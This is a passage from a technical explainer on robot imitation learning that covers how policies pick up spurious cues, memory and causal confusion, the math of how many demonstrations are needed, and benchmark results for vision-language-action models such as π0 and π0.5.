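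Longer chunks also led to more correct passwords, although a robot carrying out 50 planned actions can't react to anything until it has finished. A policy that learned to predict 50 actions but carried out only 10 before taking a new observation still did much better than one that learned to predict 10. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from learning to predict more actions, rather than from acting for longer without a new observation.

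Even so, the policy tracked its progress less well in its own runs than in the expert's. Mark and colleagues tried to fix this by training it to report how many buttons it had pressed, which is what it needed to remember. It became better at this on unseen expert runs, but its success rate at typing the password fell from 56% to 19%. They conclude that the main problem is coverage, because experts rarely make mistakes and the demonstrations therefore contain few histories like those of an error-prone policy. A sign of progress that the policy learns from smooth runs may mean something else in a run with many mistakes.

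### When memory helps

Memory is most useful when the current view leaves out something the policy needs, such as the car's speed or the block's starting place. The number of demonstrations needed to learn to use memory depends heavily on the task. *Workspace Models* (2026) argues that robot data are usually too limited for training on full histories. But Agarwal and colleagues got good results from 12 demonstrations of a task in which a robot grasped a brick, moved it and later put it back. The same task with pushing instead of grasping needed 48. Grasping is more forgiving, since a grip that is a centimetre off still holds the brick. The grasping demonstrations also came from a program, which is probably more consistent than a person.

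With too little data, the pushing policies failed mostly at the pushing itself. When they did manage to push the block back, they usually remembered which side it had come from. For such cases, Agarwal and colleagues propose training one policy on histories of many lengths, so that it learns the movements from short histories and can still use long ones. With half the usual data, this policy succeeded 1.25 to 2 times as often as the best policy trained in the ordinary way with long histories. *Gated Memory Policy* (2026) proposes a learned gate so that the policy uses its memory only when the task requires it. On the paper's own benchmark, this improved average success by 30.1% over policies that always used long histories.

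Mark and colleagues shorten the history by showing the policy only the frames with important events, such as a button press, which a pretrained vision-language model picks out. A robot that misses the sugar bowl three times before filling its spoon therefore has nearly the same history as one that succeeds at once, so the demonstrations cover both cases. On four real-world tasks, their method's success rate was 70% higher than that of the best alternative they tried.

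Choosing frames by time can create a new spurious cue. Zhang and An (2026), in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, studied a *vision-language-action model*, a robot policy built on a pretrained model that takes images and a written instruction and outputs actions. The robot had to pick up and place a cube a given number of times, then press a button. The model's memory held 32 frames spread evenly over the run, each stamped with the time.

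The researchers made the robot pause twice for five seconds, which changed nothing on the table. Successful runs fell from 47 in 50 to 16, and in almost all the failures the robot pressed the button too early. When the researchers kept the pauses out of the robot's memory, success recovered almost completely. In the demonstrations, elapsed time alone predicted the number of completed repetitions with 89% accuracy, and the policy had learned to use elapsed time as a measure of progress. Speeding up the time stamps by half, without any pauses, cut success to 18 runs in 50, and every failure was an early press.

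A model trained without time stamps still succeeded in only 21 of 50 runs with pauses, because the frames from each pause took up space in its memory. Adding pauses to the training data did not solve the problem either, and it made the robot worse at counting in runs without pauses. Recording events instead of evenly spaced frames recovered at least half of the lost success without retraining.

A policy may also respond to its memory without using it correctly. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (Zhang, Xiang and Chen, 2026) tested a robot policy that had to return a block to whichever of two trays it came from. The policy had completed all 20 of its ordinary trial runs. The test used 64 pairs of histories that differed in the starting tray but ended in exactly the same view, with both trays empty. Switching the history changed the policy's movements in every pair,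 but the policy chose the right tray for both histories in every repeat of the test in only 20 pairs. That standard is strict, since one wrong choice fails the whole pair, but on a real two-armed robot, five of the nine attempts that ended with the block in a tray put it in the wrong one.

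## How many demonstrations does it take to tell a cause from a coincidence?

Zhang and An's robot pressed its button too early because elapsed time had been a good guide to progress in its demonstrations. Whether more demonstrations would correct such a mistake depends on why the cue and the action occurred together. If they did so by chance, about twenty demonstrations are usually enough to show this. If the person collecting the data always paired them, or if both depend on something the learner can't see, the learner can still be wrong after thousands of demonstrations.

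### Coincidences that disappear

Suppose the expert takes one of two actions in each demonstration, such as turning left or right, and each irrelevant feature of the scene is present or absent like the toss of a fair coin. The chance that a given feature is present exactly when the expert turns left, in all of n independent demonstrations, is (1/2)ⁿ. A feature that is always *absent* when the expert turns left would be just as useful to the learner, so the chance of a perfect fit is twice that:

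$$P(\text{perfect fit}) = 2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n} = 2^{\,1-n}$$

A single demonstration can't rule out any of its features as a cause of success. Suppose each irrelevant feature has two equally likely values, set independently in each demonstration. The chance that such a feature has the same value in all ten demonstrations is 1 in 512, so a learner with 1,000 of them should expect about two to look like causes by coincidence. After twenty demonstrations, the expected number is about 0.002.

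Extra features raise the requirement slowly. To keep the expected number of accidental fits among m features below δ, a learner needs

$$n \ge 1+\log_2\frac{m}{\delta}$$

With δ at 0.01, this requires 18 demonstrations for 1,000 features and 28 for a million. If the 153,600 features from Chen and colleagues' image encoder behaved like coin tosses, about 300 would fit ten demonstrations by accident, and 25 demonstrations would be enough to rule them out.

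These numbers are optimistic, because a network can also combine features. Any two features have a 50% chance of agreeing, and 1,000 features make 499,500 pairs, of which about 976 would fit ten demonstrations. Lopsided data make coincidental matches even more likely. If the expert turns left 90% of the time and an unrelated feature is present 90% of the time, the two match in 82% of demonstrations. Out of 1,000 such features, about 137 would fit all ten.

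### Patterns that come from the data collection

The robot that pulled books off a shelf had a different problem, because a white background really was correlated with the horizontal pull in its demonstrations. Suppose an operator records most horizontal pulls at one table, so that the background predicts the right action 95% of the time. The chance of seeing no exceptions in n demonstrations is 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.60 for ten and 0.006 for a hundred. It takes 59 demonstrations to have a 95% chance of at least one exception. If the background predicts the right action 99% of the time, it takes 299, and if it always does, no number of demonstrations will include an exception.

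One exception may not be enough either, since a network can still rely on a background that rarely misleads it instead of a cause that it often fails to detect, as happened with the brake light.

Changing how one collects the data is usually easier than collecting more. If the operator tosses a coin to choose the background before each demonstration, the background has a 1 in 512 chance of fitting ten demonstrations. Some preschoolers in a study by Buchsbaum and colleagues likewise dropped a useless first step after seeing it vary.

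### Ten thousand frames from ten runs

Ten runs of 1,000 frames give a network 10,000 training examples. But the table, the lighting and the camera position usually stay the same throughout a run, so the data contain only ten independent observations of how these features relate to the task. In imitation learning theory, *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines the data as a set of independent runs, without assuming that the steps within a run are independent.

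Survey statisticians have a formula for how much such clustered data are worth when one estimates an average. For n runs of T steps, where ρ is the correlation between two steps of the same run, the effective number of samples is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nT}{1+(T-1)\rho}$$

If a feature is fixed within each run, ρ is 1 and the 10,000 frames count as ten independent samples. They count as about 99 when ρ is 0.1, and as the full 10,000 only when ρ is 0.

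In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) train on 40 runs of 500 steps, which they count as 20,000 samples. In one of their tasks, an airline's pricing depends on seasonal demand, which changes roughly every 30 steps, so the data cover about 670 different states of demand. If demand had stayed the same throughout each run, the data would have covered 40.

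### When several rules fit equally well

If two rules predict every demonstration equally well, the data can't choose between them. In Bayesian terms, the likelihoods cancel and only the prior probabilities remain:

$$\frac{P(h_1\mid \text{data})}{P(h_2\mid \text{data})}=\frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}$$

Suppose a learner initially considers the background rule 100 times as probable as the true one, because the background rule is simpler. It also assumes that the expert slips in 10% of demonstrations. Each exception to the background rule then multiplies the odds in favor of the true rule by nine, so the learner needs three exceptions to favor the true rule. If exceptions turn up in 5% of demonstrations, seeing three takes about 60 demonstrations on average.

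Training can affect a neural network much as explicit starting odds would. For example, suppose a very small model must output +1 for braking and −1 for not braking. It receives the brake light as a strong signal of +3 or −3, and a pedestrian as a faint signal of +1 or −1. Both signals match the expert's action in every frame. The model multiplies each signal by a weight and adds the results. The weights start at zero, and each training step changes them in proportion to the size of the signal. The light's weight therefore stays three times the pedestrian's, and training ends with weights of 0.3 for the light and 0.1 for the pedestrian.

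The light now supplies 90% of the output. When a pedestrian steps out and the light is off, the light contributes −0.9 and the pedestrian contributes +0.1, so the output is −0.8 and the car doesn't brake. Either signal alone would have fitted the data perfectly, so the model relies on the light only because the light was easier to learn.

If the light is wrong in 2% of frames, the best weights ignore it. But training approaches those weights slowly, because so few frames push the weights in that direction. In this example, the final correction is about 140 times slower than the initial fit. An engineer who stops training when the error looks low gets a policy that still follows the light. Real networks aren't this simple, so the example doesn't show how strong the preference is in practice. The example is consistent with Spencer and colleagues' view that the learner's remaining errors are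 unevenly spread, because the learner relies on features that predict the expert well but change once the policy acts.

A preference for simple rules often helps. It would eliminate most of the 976 accidental pairs, for example. But it misleads when the real cause is harder to extract than the coincidence.

### When the expert sees more than the learner

So far, the learner's input has included the real cause. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a learner that imitates drivers filmed by drones. The drivers respond to the tail light of the car in front, but the drones can't film that light from overhead.

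In their simplified version, every variable is 0 or 1. The driver always takes the right action, which is 1 when the tail light matches the traffic situation and 0 when it doesn't. The light matches at random half the time, but the film doesn't show it, so the driver appears to choose 0 and 1 equally often in every situation. A clone that copies this behavior perfectly scores 0.5, compared with the driver's 1. More films wouldn't raise the clone's score, because they would show the same even split.

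Zhang and colleagues call an expert's performance *imitable* if the recordings determine a policy that does equally well in every world consistent with a given causal graph. Their test starts by deleting the arrows that lead out of the action. It then looks for a set of variables Z, all visible to the learner before it acts, that makes the action X independent of the reward Y in the remaining graph:

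$$(X \perp Y \mid Z)\ \text{in}\ \mathcal{G}_{\underline{X}}$$

If such a set Z exists, cloning from Z alone matches the expert, given enough data. Otherwise, the graph alone can't guarantee that any policy will match the expert. The drone example fails the test because the tail light affects both the driver's action and the outcome. If the light affected only the driver, the example would pass, so a learner can safely miss an expert's superstition about something the learner can't see.

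The test can also rule out features the learner does see. In Zhang and colleagues' driving experiment, the recordings included the braking of a car on the left, which depended on the tail light and the weather. The weather also affected the reward. A clone that used the speed of the car in front got almost the same distribution of rewards as the driver (a distance of 0.002). Adding the left-hand car's braking raised the distance to 0.29, because the clone then tied its own speed to the weather, which the driver never did.

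A learner can sometimes match the expert even when the problem fails the test, because the graph leaves out the actual probabilities. In one example, an expert with hidden information succeeds 82% of the time. A learner that copies how often the expert takes each action would succeed about 70% of the time, but one that always takes the more common action would match the expert's 82%. To learn this from recordings, the learner needs data on how the action produces its effect, and on the outcome or a stand-in for it.

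Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, extend the test to several actions in a row and show that a second sensor can replace a missing one. In their example, a driver responds to car horns, but the recordings have no sound. If the learner has side cameras, it can infer from the surrounding cars whether somebody is honking and match the driver. Without the cameras, it scores 0.5 whatever it does. A sequence can be imitable even when one of its actions is not, as long as a later action makes the earlier mistake irrelevant.

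### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

Hidden information causes a further problem for a learner that remembers its own actions. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) use a game with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on recordings of the expert learns that the opened box always contains the prize. When the model plays without knowing where the prize is, it opens a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

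This is the *causal delusion*, in which a model treats its own past actions as evidence about the hidden fact. Let θ be the hidden fact, a an action and o what the learner sees afterwards. The deluded and the correct updates are

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

$$P(\theta\mid do(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

The extra factor P(a | θ) is how likely the expert would be to take that action if θ were true. It should be included when the model observes the expert's action, but not when the model chose the action itself without knowing θ.

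Ortega and colleagues also tried a game with five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the learner chooses its first arm at random and gets arm 3. The table shows the probability it should then assign to arm 3 being the best, starting from 20%.

| | Arm 3 pays | Arm 3 doesn't pay |
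|---|---|---|
| Treats the pull as the expert's | 82% | 33% |
| Treats the pull as its own | 43% | 8% |

The deluded learner becomes *more* confident in arm 3 after pulling it and getting no reward. It treats its own pull as an expert's, and an expert would be six times as likely to pull the best arm as a given inferior one, so the pull multiplies the odds in favour of arm 3 over any other arm by six. The failure divides those odds by only three, so overall they double. This feedback loop can therefore continue without any rewards, whereas Skinner's needed food.

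In two of the three 20-pull runs that Ortega and colleagues show, the deluded learner mostly pulled a wrong arm. The correct update led to the best arm in all three runs. More recordings would not help, because they would only give the learner a more accurate estimate of a factor it shouldn't use. The delusion does little harm if the learner's observations quickly reveal the hidden fact.

In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) offer this as an explanation for cars that keep repeating their last action. On their account, when a car has stopped, its driving policy in effect treats its own braking as evidence that there was a reason to brake. This adds to the previous section's explanation that repeating the last action is an easy way to predict what the expert does.

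In a similar five-armed game of 2,000 steps, small changes in how often the expert made mistakes, or in how noisy the feedback was, determined whether the cloned learner matched the expert or stayed with its first random choice. Surprisingly, cloning worked over a wider range of feedback when the expert made more mistakes. The slot machine example shows why. If the expert pulled the best arm only 25% of the time and each other arm about 19%, a pull would multiply the odds by 1.3 instead of six, and a single failure would outweigh that evidence.

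### What asking the expert adds

DAgger, in which the expert labels situations the learner has reached, also corrects the delusion. The expert knows the hidden fact, so the learner learns from the labels what to do after its own mistaken choices. Swamy and colleagues prove that learners trained on their own runs can match the expert's average reward in the long run if the history eventually reveals the hidden fact and early mistakes are recoverable. This also holds for some methods in which the learner practises in the environment without asking the expert for labels. Offline cloning has no such guarantee, because the learner's early mistakes can mislead it for the rest of the run.

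Their experiments with simulated robots are consistent with this. The expert knew a target speed, which was redrawn for each run, and in one task the learner could see only whether it was moving too fast or too slowly. Letting the learner see the last five steps reduced the reward of cloned policies but did not sharply reduce that of policies trained with DAgger. They ran each condition only four times. Interaction can't help the learner in the drone example, because each tail light affects only one decision and leaves nothing in the history to learn from.

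Spencer and colleagues sort problems by whether they require interaction. Interaction is unnecessary when the network can represent the expert's policy exactly and there is enough data. In their hard regime, the network can't represent the policy exactly and the learner reaches situations the expert never visits, so someone has to ask the expert what to do there.

In the intermediate "Goldilocks" regime, the network can't represent the expert exactly, but the expert has occasionally been in every situation the learner reaches. If the learner is at most C times as likely as the expert to be in any situation, cloning's worst-case shortfall over H steps is about HCuε, where u and ε mean the same as in DAgger's guarantee. If C is 3 and the other numbers are those of the earlier DAgger example, cloning's bound falls from 20,000 to 300, while DAgger's is 100.

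Viano and colleagues identify another advantage of interaction. Their algorithm, OVI, asks the expert which actions it would take in the situations the learner reaches, and the learner only needs to be able to represent how much future reward each action would bring under the expert's policy. These values can be much simpler than the policy itself, for example when the expert chooses arbitrarily between equally good actions. The researchers prove that learning this way requires interaction, because without it the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the number of possible situations or with the complexity of the expert's policy.

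In the tests, learners got either ten demonstrations or ten rounds of questions to the expert. OVI outperformed cloning and DAgger, most clearly when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. But OVI has no access to the rewards, so it can drop an expert's useless habit only if none of the reward estimates it considers gives that habit any value.

The number of questions that their guarantee requires grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate estimates, much as the result of the coin-toss calculation grows with the logarithm of the number of features. For a ten-step task with a total reward of at most 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the other terms come to about a billion questions, before constants and logarithms. The guarantee therefore can't explain why ten rounds were enough in practice.

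### Imitating from recordings alone

Often nobody can question the expert, so Shao and colleagues work with fixed recordings. They distinguish facts that only the expert knows from disturbances that nobody sees. In their airline example, the experts know the season, but fluctuating operating costs shift the recorded prices without the experts knowing, and a clone treats those shifts as deliberate.

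Their method assumes that disturbances k or more steps apart are independent. Whatever happened at least k steps ago then can't be related to the present disturbance, so the method looks for a policy π that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[a_t-\pi(h_t)\mid h_{t-k}\big]=0$$

where h is the history. In other words, the policy's errors must average out to zero given the older history. In the pricing task, plain cloning did about as badly as acting at random, and adding the history to it didn't help. The new method came closest to the expert there and also did best on three simulated robots. Its results got worse as the disturbances lasted longer, because old history then reveals less about the present. It also requires the disturbance to be simply added to the action, and somebody has to supply k, which the data generally can't confirm.

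The 2026 method of Tagor and colleagues, which relies on a causal graph instead, helped more clearly in some mazes than in others. In the largest humanoid maze, cloning succeeded in 8% of runs with the safe observations and 5% without them, a difference within the margin of error. The expert succeeded in only 7%.

Their training records show that such a fault can stay hidden as long as the wind behaves as it did in the demonstrations. Under those conditions, policies that used the misleading compass earned about as much reward as those that ignored it, and sometimes more.

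## Do today's robot policies still rely on spurious cues?

Most of the policies described so far learned only from demonstrations of a single task. Current robot policies have usually learned from far more data before they are trained on a specific task. Engineers start with a model trained on images and text from the web, then train it to output robot movements. The result is called a vision-language-action model. π0, a widely used one from the company Physical Intelligence, learned from about 10,000 hours of robot recordings, according to Kadam and Parsa's survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). Many academic models use Open X-Embodiment, which pools more than a million robot runs from 21 institutions. To adapt a model to a new task, engineers *fine-tune* it, which means they continue its training on demonstrations of that task, often about 50.

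Both stages rely mainly on behavioural cloning, so spurious cues can enter at either. If a laboratory films each task at a different bench, the background and camera angle predict the task. If the target object always sits in the same place, the policy can learn to move the arm to that place rather than to the object. If each scene comes with only one instruction, the instruction adds no information beyond what is in the picture.

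Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbot*, express this redundancy as

$$I(d; e \mid s) = I(d; e) - \mathcal{R}$$

where d is the decision, e is the evidence that should settle it, s is the shortcut, and 𝓡 is the information about d that s duplicates. Suppose half the recordings show a kitchen, where the robot always picks up a bowl, and half show an office, where it always picks up a cup. The instruction carries one bit of information about which object to pick up, but the room duplicates all of it, so the instruction adds nothing. If both tasks occur equally often in both rooms, the room duplicates nothing and the robot needs the instruction.

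### Datasets that barely overlap

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that pooling data from many laboratories creates this redundancy. When told to put a spoon on a towel, three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment kept picking up a Coke can instead. The spoon task and the can task came from different datasets in the pool.

The researchers took the first image of each run in 27 of the pooled datasets and turned it into a list of numbers with pretrained vision networks. They scored the variety within each dataset as

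$$S_{\text{diversity}} = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-t\lVert u-v\rVert^2}\right]}$$

where u and v are two images drawn at random, and t sets how similar images must be to count as near-duplicates. If all the images are identical, the score is 1. The robot datasets scored far below common image collections, and even DROID, which its makers designed to be varied, was several orders of magnitude below. That sounds worse than it is, because the formula is exponential. With t at 20, the value they used, raising the squared distance between every pair of images from 0.5 to 1 multiplies the score by about 22,000. The robot datasets also formed separate clusters with little overlap, which Xing and colleagues call *fragmentation*.

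For two datasets that share no tasks and no camera views, they derive how strongly the view predicts the task:

$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{4}{C_{\text{diversity}}+4}$$

Here u is the task, v is the view, and C is the total entropy of tasks and views within the two datasets, in bits. With one task and one view per laboratory, C is 0 and the result is 1, so the view identifies the task. With four tasks and four views per laboratory, all equally common, C is 8 and the result is one third.

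Part of that improvement comes from how they scale the measure. The view still identifies the laboratory that made the recording, which narrows eight possible tasks to four, however many views each laboratory adds. Removing that clue requires the laboratories to use the same tasks or the same views in similar proportions. Suppose one laboratory uses task 1 in 90% of its runs and, independently, view 1 in 90%, while the other favours task 2 and view 2 just as strongly. Both laboratories use both tasks and both views, but the task number still matches the view number in 82% of the pooled runs.

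Xing and colleagues tested the explanation in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They paired one range of camera angles with one set of object positions and a second range with another set, then swapped the pairings at test time. Varying the angles more within each range, or narrowing the gap between the ranges, made all three policies they tried rely less on shortcuts. But when they increased the number of camera angles from two to ten by giving each task its own, one policy's success rate under swapped pairings fell to zero.

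They also fine-tuned π0 on a real robot with two objects, each filmed by a different camera. When they asked for one object while using the other's camera, the robot succeeded 20% of the time and often went for the object usually filmed by that camera. Adding demonstrations of a third object filmed by both cameras raised success to 75%, and the robot no longer chose objects based on the camera. Generating artificial images of each scene from the other camera's position raised success from 20% to 55%.

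The third object weakened the correlation without removing it. If it made up half the recordings, the measure above would fall from 1 to 0.4. But each camera now went with two tasks, so the robot needed the instruction to predict the demonstrated movements. The experiment is small, and Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't identified which cues policies use after training on the full pool.

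### Familiar tasks with small changes

Policies now often score above 95% on LIBERO, but its test tasks are the training tasks with object positions changed too little to notice. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) made larger changes by altering the objects' colour or size, moving objects, rewording instructions, changing the background, or asking for a different task in the same scene.

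A policy told to pick up the salad dressing still made the grasping motions after the researchers had removed the bottle, and it grabbed alphabet soup when they put that in the bottle's place. It also fetched the dressing when the instruction read "xxx". This is easier to defend than grasping at a missing bottle, because doing the usual task is a reasonable guess when the instruction is meaningless.

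The table compares π0 and its successor π0.5 with four systems from autumn 2026: PatchWAM from *An Action Is Worth One Patch*, the policies in *HABILIS Brain 0* and *Video Prediction Policy 2*, and a reasoning model from *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*. The figures are success rates averaged over LIBERO's four groups of tasks.

| Policy | Reworded instruction | Altered objects | Moved objects | Different task |
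|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | 95.8% | 96.0% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| PatchWAM | 96.8% | 80.8% | 8.8% | 5.0% |
| HABILIS | 93.0% | 71.9% | 18.1% | 21.5% |
| Video Prediction Policy 2 | not given | not given | 42.3% | 47.8% |
| Reasoning model | 73.3% | 60.2% | 57.5% | 57.4% |

A policy that ignored instructions would still score well when they were reworded, so a high score on that test doesn't show that a policy understands language. Such a policy would fail when the task changed, as π0 and π0.5 almost always did. The reasoning model does worst on reworded instructions and best on new tasks, as one would expect from a policy that depends on what the instruction means.

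In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene. Success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to carry out the original task, which clumsiness alone would not explain. With a blank instruction, one policy, OpenVLA-OFT, did about as well as with the real one on one group of tasks, but much worse on long tasks.

Comparing scores for moved objects requires some care. *RageVLA* (2026) points out that LIBERO-PRO has two position tests, but its leaderboard includes only the one that swaps objects. Scores also depend on how far the objects move. In Zhou and colleagues' own trials, π0 failed completely once an object moved more than 0.2 units, while π0.5 still sometimes succeeded up to about 0.4.

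LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 variants of the standard tasks, covering seven kinds of change. *ΔWAM* (2026) collects these results:

| Policy | Unchanged | Camera moved | Robot starts elsewhere | New background | New layout | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, original test | 94.2% | 13.8% | 6.0% | 81.4% | 68.9% | 53.6% |
| π0, later rerun | 91.3% | 61.0% | 40.8% | 84.1% | 76.4% | 69.4% |
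| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all tasks | 97.6% | 55.6% | 21.7% | 91.0% | 68.7% | 67.9% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 75.4% | 77.5% | 94.6% | 85.7% | 85.7% |

The two rows for π0 differ so much that details of the fine-tuning or testing must matter a lot. A low score also doesn't necessarily mean that a policy relied on a spurious cue. Moving the camera changes which arm movement fits a given image, so a policy trained with one camera may fail because it hasn't learned which movements fit the new view. New backgrounds, which would expose a superstition about the tabletop, lowered scores much less.

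The newest policies still fail much more often under a wider range of disturbances. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven policies under 22 disturbances, including blurred images and delayed commands. Success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%, and π0.5 did best at 62.7%. Distracting text in the instruction, even in its mildest form, cut two policies' success rates almost to zero, while the other five kept roughly 60–73% of their normal success. Extra objects on the table were the least harmful disturbance.

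### Predicting the future without the background

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents DILL, a two-stage method intended to prevent camera angles and backgrounds from influencing the policy's actions.

They begin with short clips from robot recordings and make altered copies, with a different viewpoint, background, camera setting or amount of visual noise. A *task encoder* learns to give altered copies of the same clip similar summaries. A *domain encoder* learns to give different clips similar summaries if they have the same alteration. Both minimise

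$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z_i,z_i^+)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{B}\exp(\text{sim}(z_i,z_k^+)/\tau)}$$

where z_i is the summary of clip i, z_i⁺ is the summary of its partner, B is the number of pairs and τ is a scaling constant. The loss is low when each clip resembles its own partner more than it resembles the others' partners. A further term discourages the two encoders from storing the same information.

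In the second stage, the policy learns to imitate the demonstrations and to predict the task encoder's summary of the next few frames. This prediction is called the *latent lookahead*. The policy also forms a summary of the present, and training pushes that summary to be unrelated to the domain encoder's. The policy chooses actions using only the lookahead and its summary of the present. Once the robot is running, it doesn't use the encoders.

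Kim and colleagues used Xing and colleagues' swapped-camera test. Their basic policy never completed the right task and did the task associated with the camera angle 73% of the time. Predicting ordinary summaries of the future hardly helped, as the policy still never succeeded and did the wrong task 65% of the time. DILL, which predicts a task summary of the future, succeeded 58% of the time and did the wrong task 5% of the time. On a real robot, it raised success under swapped pairings from 30% to 80%. But a version that used the task summary of the *present* reached 83%, so removing reliance on the camera cue didn't require predicting the future. Predicting the future did seem to help a little when lighting, clutter or other visual conditions changed.

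DILL averaged 69.1% on LIBERO-Plus's four visual changes. The same basic policy trained on the same altered images averaged 38.2%, so seeing varied images doesn't explain most of the gain. The comparison covered only policies without a wrist camera, and π0.5 averages about 89% on those four changes in ΔWAM's figures. On the unchanged tasks, DILL scored 81.6%, compared with 95.5% for the best policy in its comparison.

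The method assumes somebody can name the irrelevant features in advance. DILL treats viewpoint, scene appearance, camera settings and image quality as irrelevant, but doesn't address object layouts, starting positions or stock phrases in instructions. Kim and colleagues warn that a background can be irrelevant in one task and important in another.

### PerturBot's three changes to the data

Liu and colleagues describe three shortcuts. A robot may reach for whatever is prominent in its wrist camera instead of the object it was told to fetch. It may pick up a bowl when told to push it, because every bowl in its training data was picked up. And it may lift its gripper after closing it on nothing, because in successful demonstrations the gripper always lifts after it closes.

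PerturBot changes the training data in three ways:

1. It edits a distracting object into the wrist camera's images, away from the gripper's path. The recorded movement is still correct, but the most prominent object is no longer always the target. Any edit that would require a different movement is rejected.
2. It adds detailed captions, such as which hand grasps which mug and where. A caption may only use a different verb if the recording contains that action.
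3. It cuts recordings of failed attempts and random movements into pieces, and labels each with what the robot actually did, such as "move the empty gripper left and open it".

They fine-tuned π0.5 to put a named object into a named container, then tested it on 50 new arrangements. Success rose from 42% with ordinary fine-tuning to 84% with all three changes. Used alone, the changes gave 52%, 54% and 56%, in the order above. In separate trials, the share of cases in which the robot went for a distracting object fell from 68% to 20%, and the share in which it lifted after an empty grasp fell from 82% to 24%.

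The control experiments suggest that the content of the added data matters. Putting distracting objects anywhere in the image, including in the gripper's path, lowered success to 40%, and just rewording the instructions gave 44%. Removing the wrist camera reduced the distraction to 12% but also cut overall success to 26%, because the robot lost information it needed.

To penalise such blindness, Liu and colleagues devised a score that needs no robot:

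$$GF = \frac{2S(1-R)}{S+(1-R)}$$

R is how much the policy's action changes after an edit that shouldn't change it, and S is the share of the required change the policy makes after an edit that should. A policy that ignores instructions has R = 0 and S = 0, so it scores 0. Across 12 training conditions with three runs each, this score correlated with failures in the shortcut trials much more strongly than task success did (rank correlations of 0.72 and 0.31).

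With 50 arrangements per condition, the margins of error are 10 to 14 points, so the results support the overall gain but not a ranking of the three changes. PerturBot, too, depends on its designers to identify the shortcuts. It assumes that an object off the gripper's path is irrelevant and that the captions are accurate. It also can't teach a robot to recover from an empty grasp if no recording shows a recovery.

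### More data, more variety or better pretraining?

Adding more demonstrations of the same kind does little to reduce reliance on these cues. When Liu and colleagues increased the number from 125 to 1,000, the success rate of ordinary fine-tuning rose from 30% to 48%, but the robot still went for the distracting object in 66% of trials, down from 74%. If that trend continued, ordinary fine-tuning would need more than 100 million demonstrations to bring this down to PerturBot's 20%. PerturBot reached 48% success with 125 demonstrations, although it also used the failed and random recordings.

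Variety in the training data helps more, but mainly with the features that vary. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 runs with varied scenes. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% when the camera was moved, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% when the robot started in a different position. The training changes resembled the test changes, so these gains are little evidence of how the policy would handle unfamiliar kinds of change.

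π0.5 provides the strongest evidence for pretraining. Its training included data from about 100 homes, and it can clean homes it has never seen. Kadam and Parsa report that in Physical Intelligence's own tests, data from other robots and places were important for this, while web data mostly helped with unfamiliar objects. π0.5 is also far more robust than π0 on LIBERO-Plus. But policies can also become robust without large-scale robot pretraining. ΔWAM scored 87.8% without it, starting from a model pretrained on video and adding 100 hours of robot video.

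Yet the same π0.5 almost never did the new task in LIBERO-PRO, and it moved toward distracting objects after ordinary fine-tuning. A likely reason is that when each fine-tuning scene has only one task, training rewards the model for predicting movements from the scene, regardless of what it learned about language in pretraining. Pretraining can make a policy less sensitive to a new tablecloth, but the instruction still adds no information in fine-tuning data where the scene already determines the task.

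### Which demonstrations to collect

When only a few demonstrations can be collected, the most useful step is to record at least two tasks in the same scene. Otherwise the scene alone identifies the task, and the policy can succeed without using the instruction. Objects should also change places between recordings, so that location alone doesn't identify the target.

It isn't enough to balance the features against each other. Suppose an operator records these four demonstrations:

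| Instruction | Bowl | Cup | Tablecloth | Robot reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the bowl | left | right | white | left |
| Fetch the bowl | right | left | blue | right |
| Fetch the cup | left | right | blue | right |
| Fetch the cup | right | left | white | left |

Each instruction appears once with each cloth and once with each arrangement, and each cloth appears once with each arrangement. But in these recordings, the robot still reaches left whenever the cloth is white. Recording all eight combinations removes this pattern, and six recordings of each make 48, about the usual number for fine-tuning. If there are too many features to record every combination, the operator can set each irrelevant feature at random before each recording.

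If the data consist of separate batches, adding a few recordings that connect them may help more than enlarging each batch. In Xing and colleagues' experiment, one extra object filmed by both cameras was enough. They also advise holding fixed any factors that are inessential or hard to vary. For example, a camera bolted to the robot's workbench can stay there during data collection if it will be in the same place when the robot is used, which leaves more of the budget for varying objects and instructions.

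Finally, failed demonstrations are worth keeping, because deleting every missed grasp leaves the robot with no evidence that closing the gripper can fail. Liu and colleagues' results support labelling these recordings with what happened, but the operator should also record a few recoveries, in which the robot closes the gripper on nothing, opens it and tries again.

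## What do language models copy from a handful of examples?

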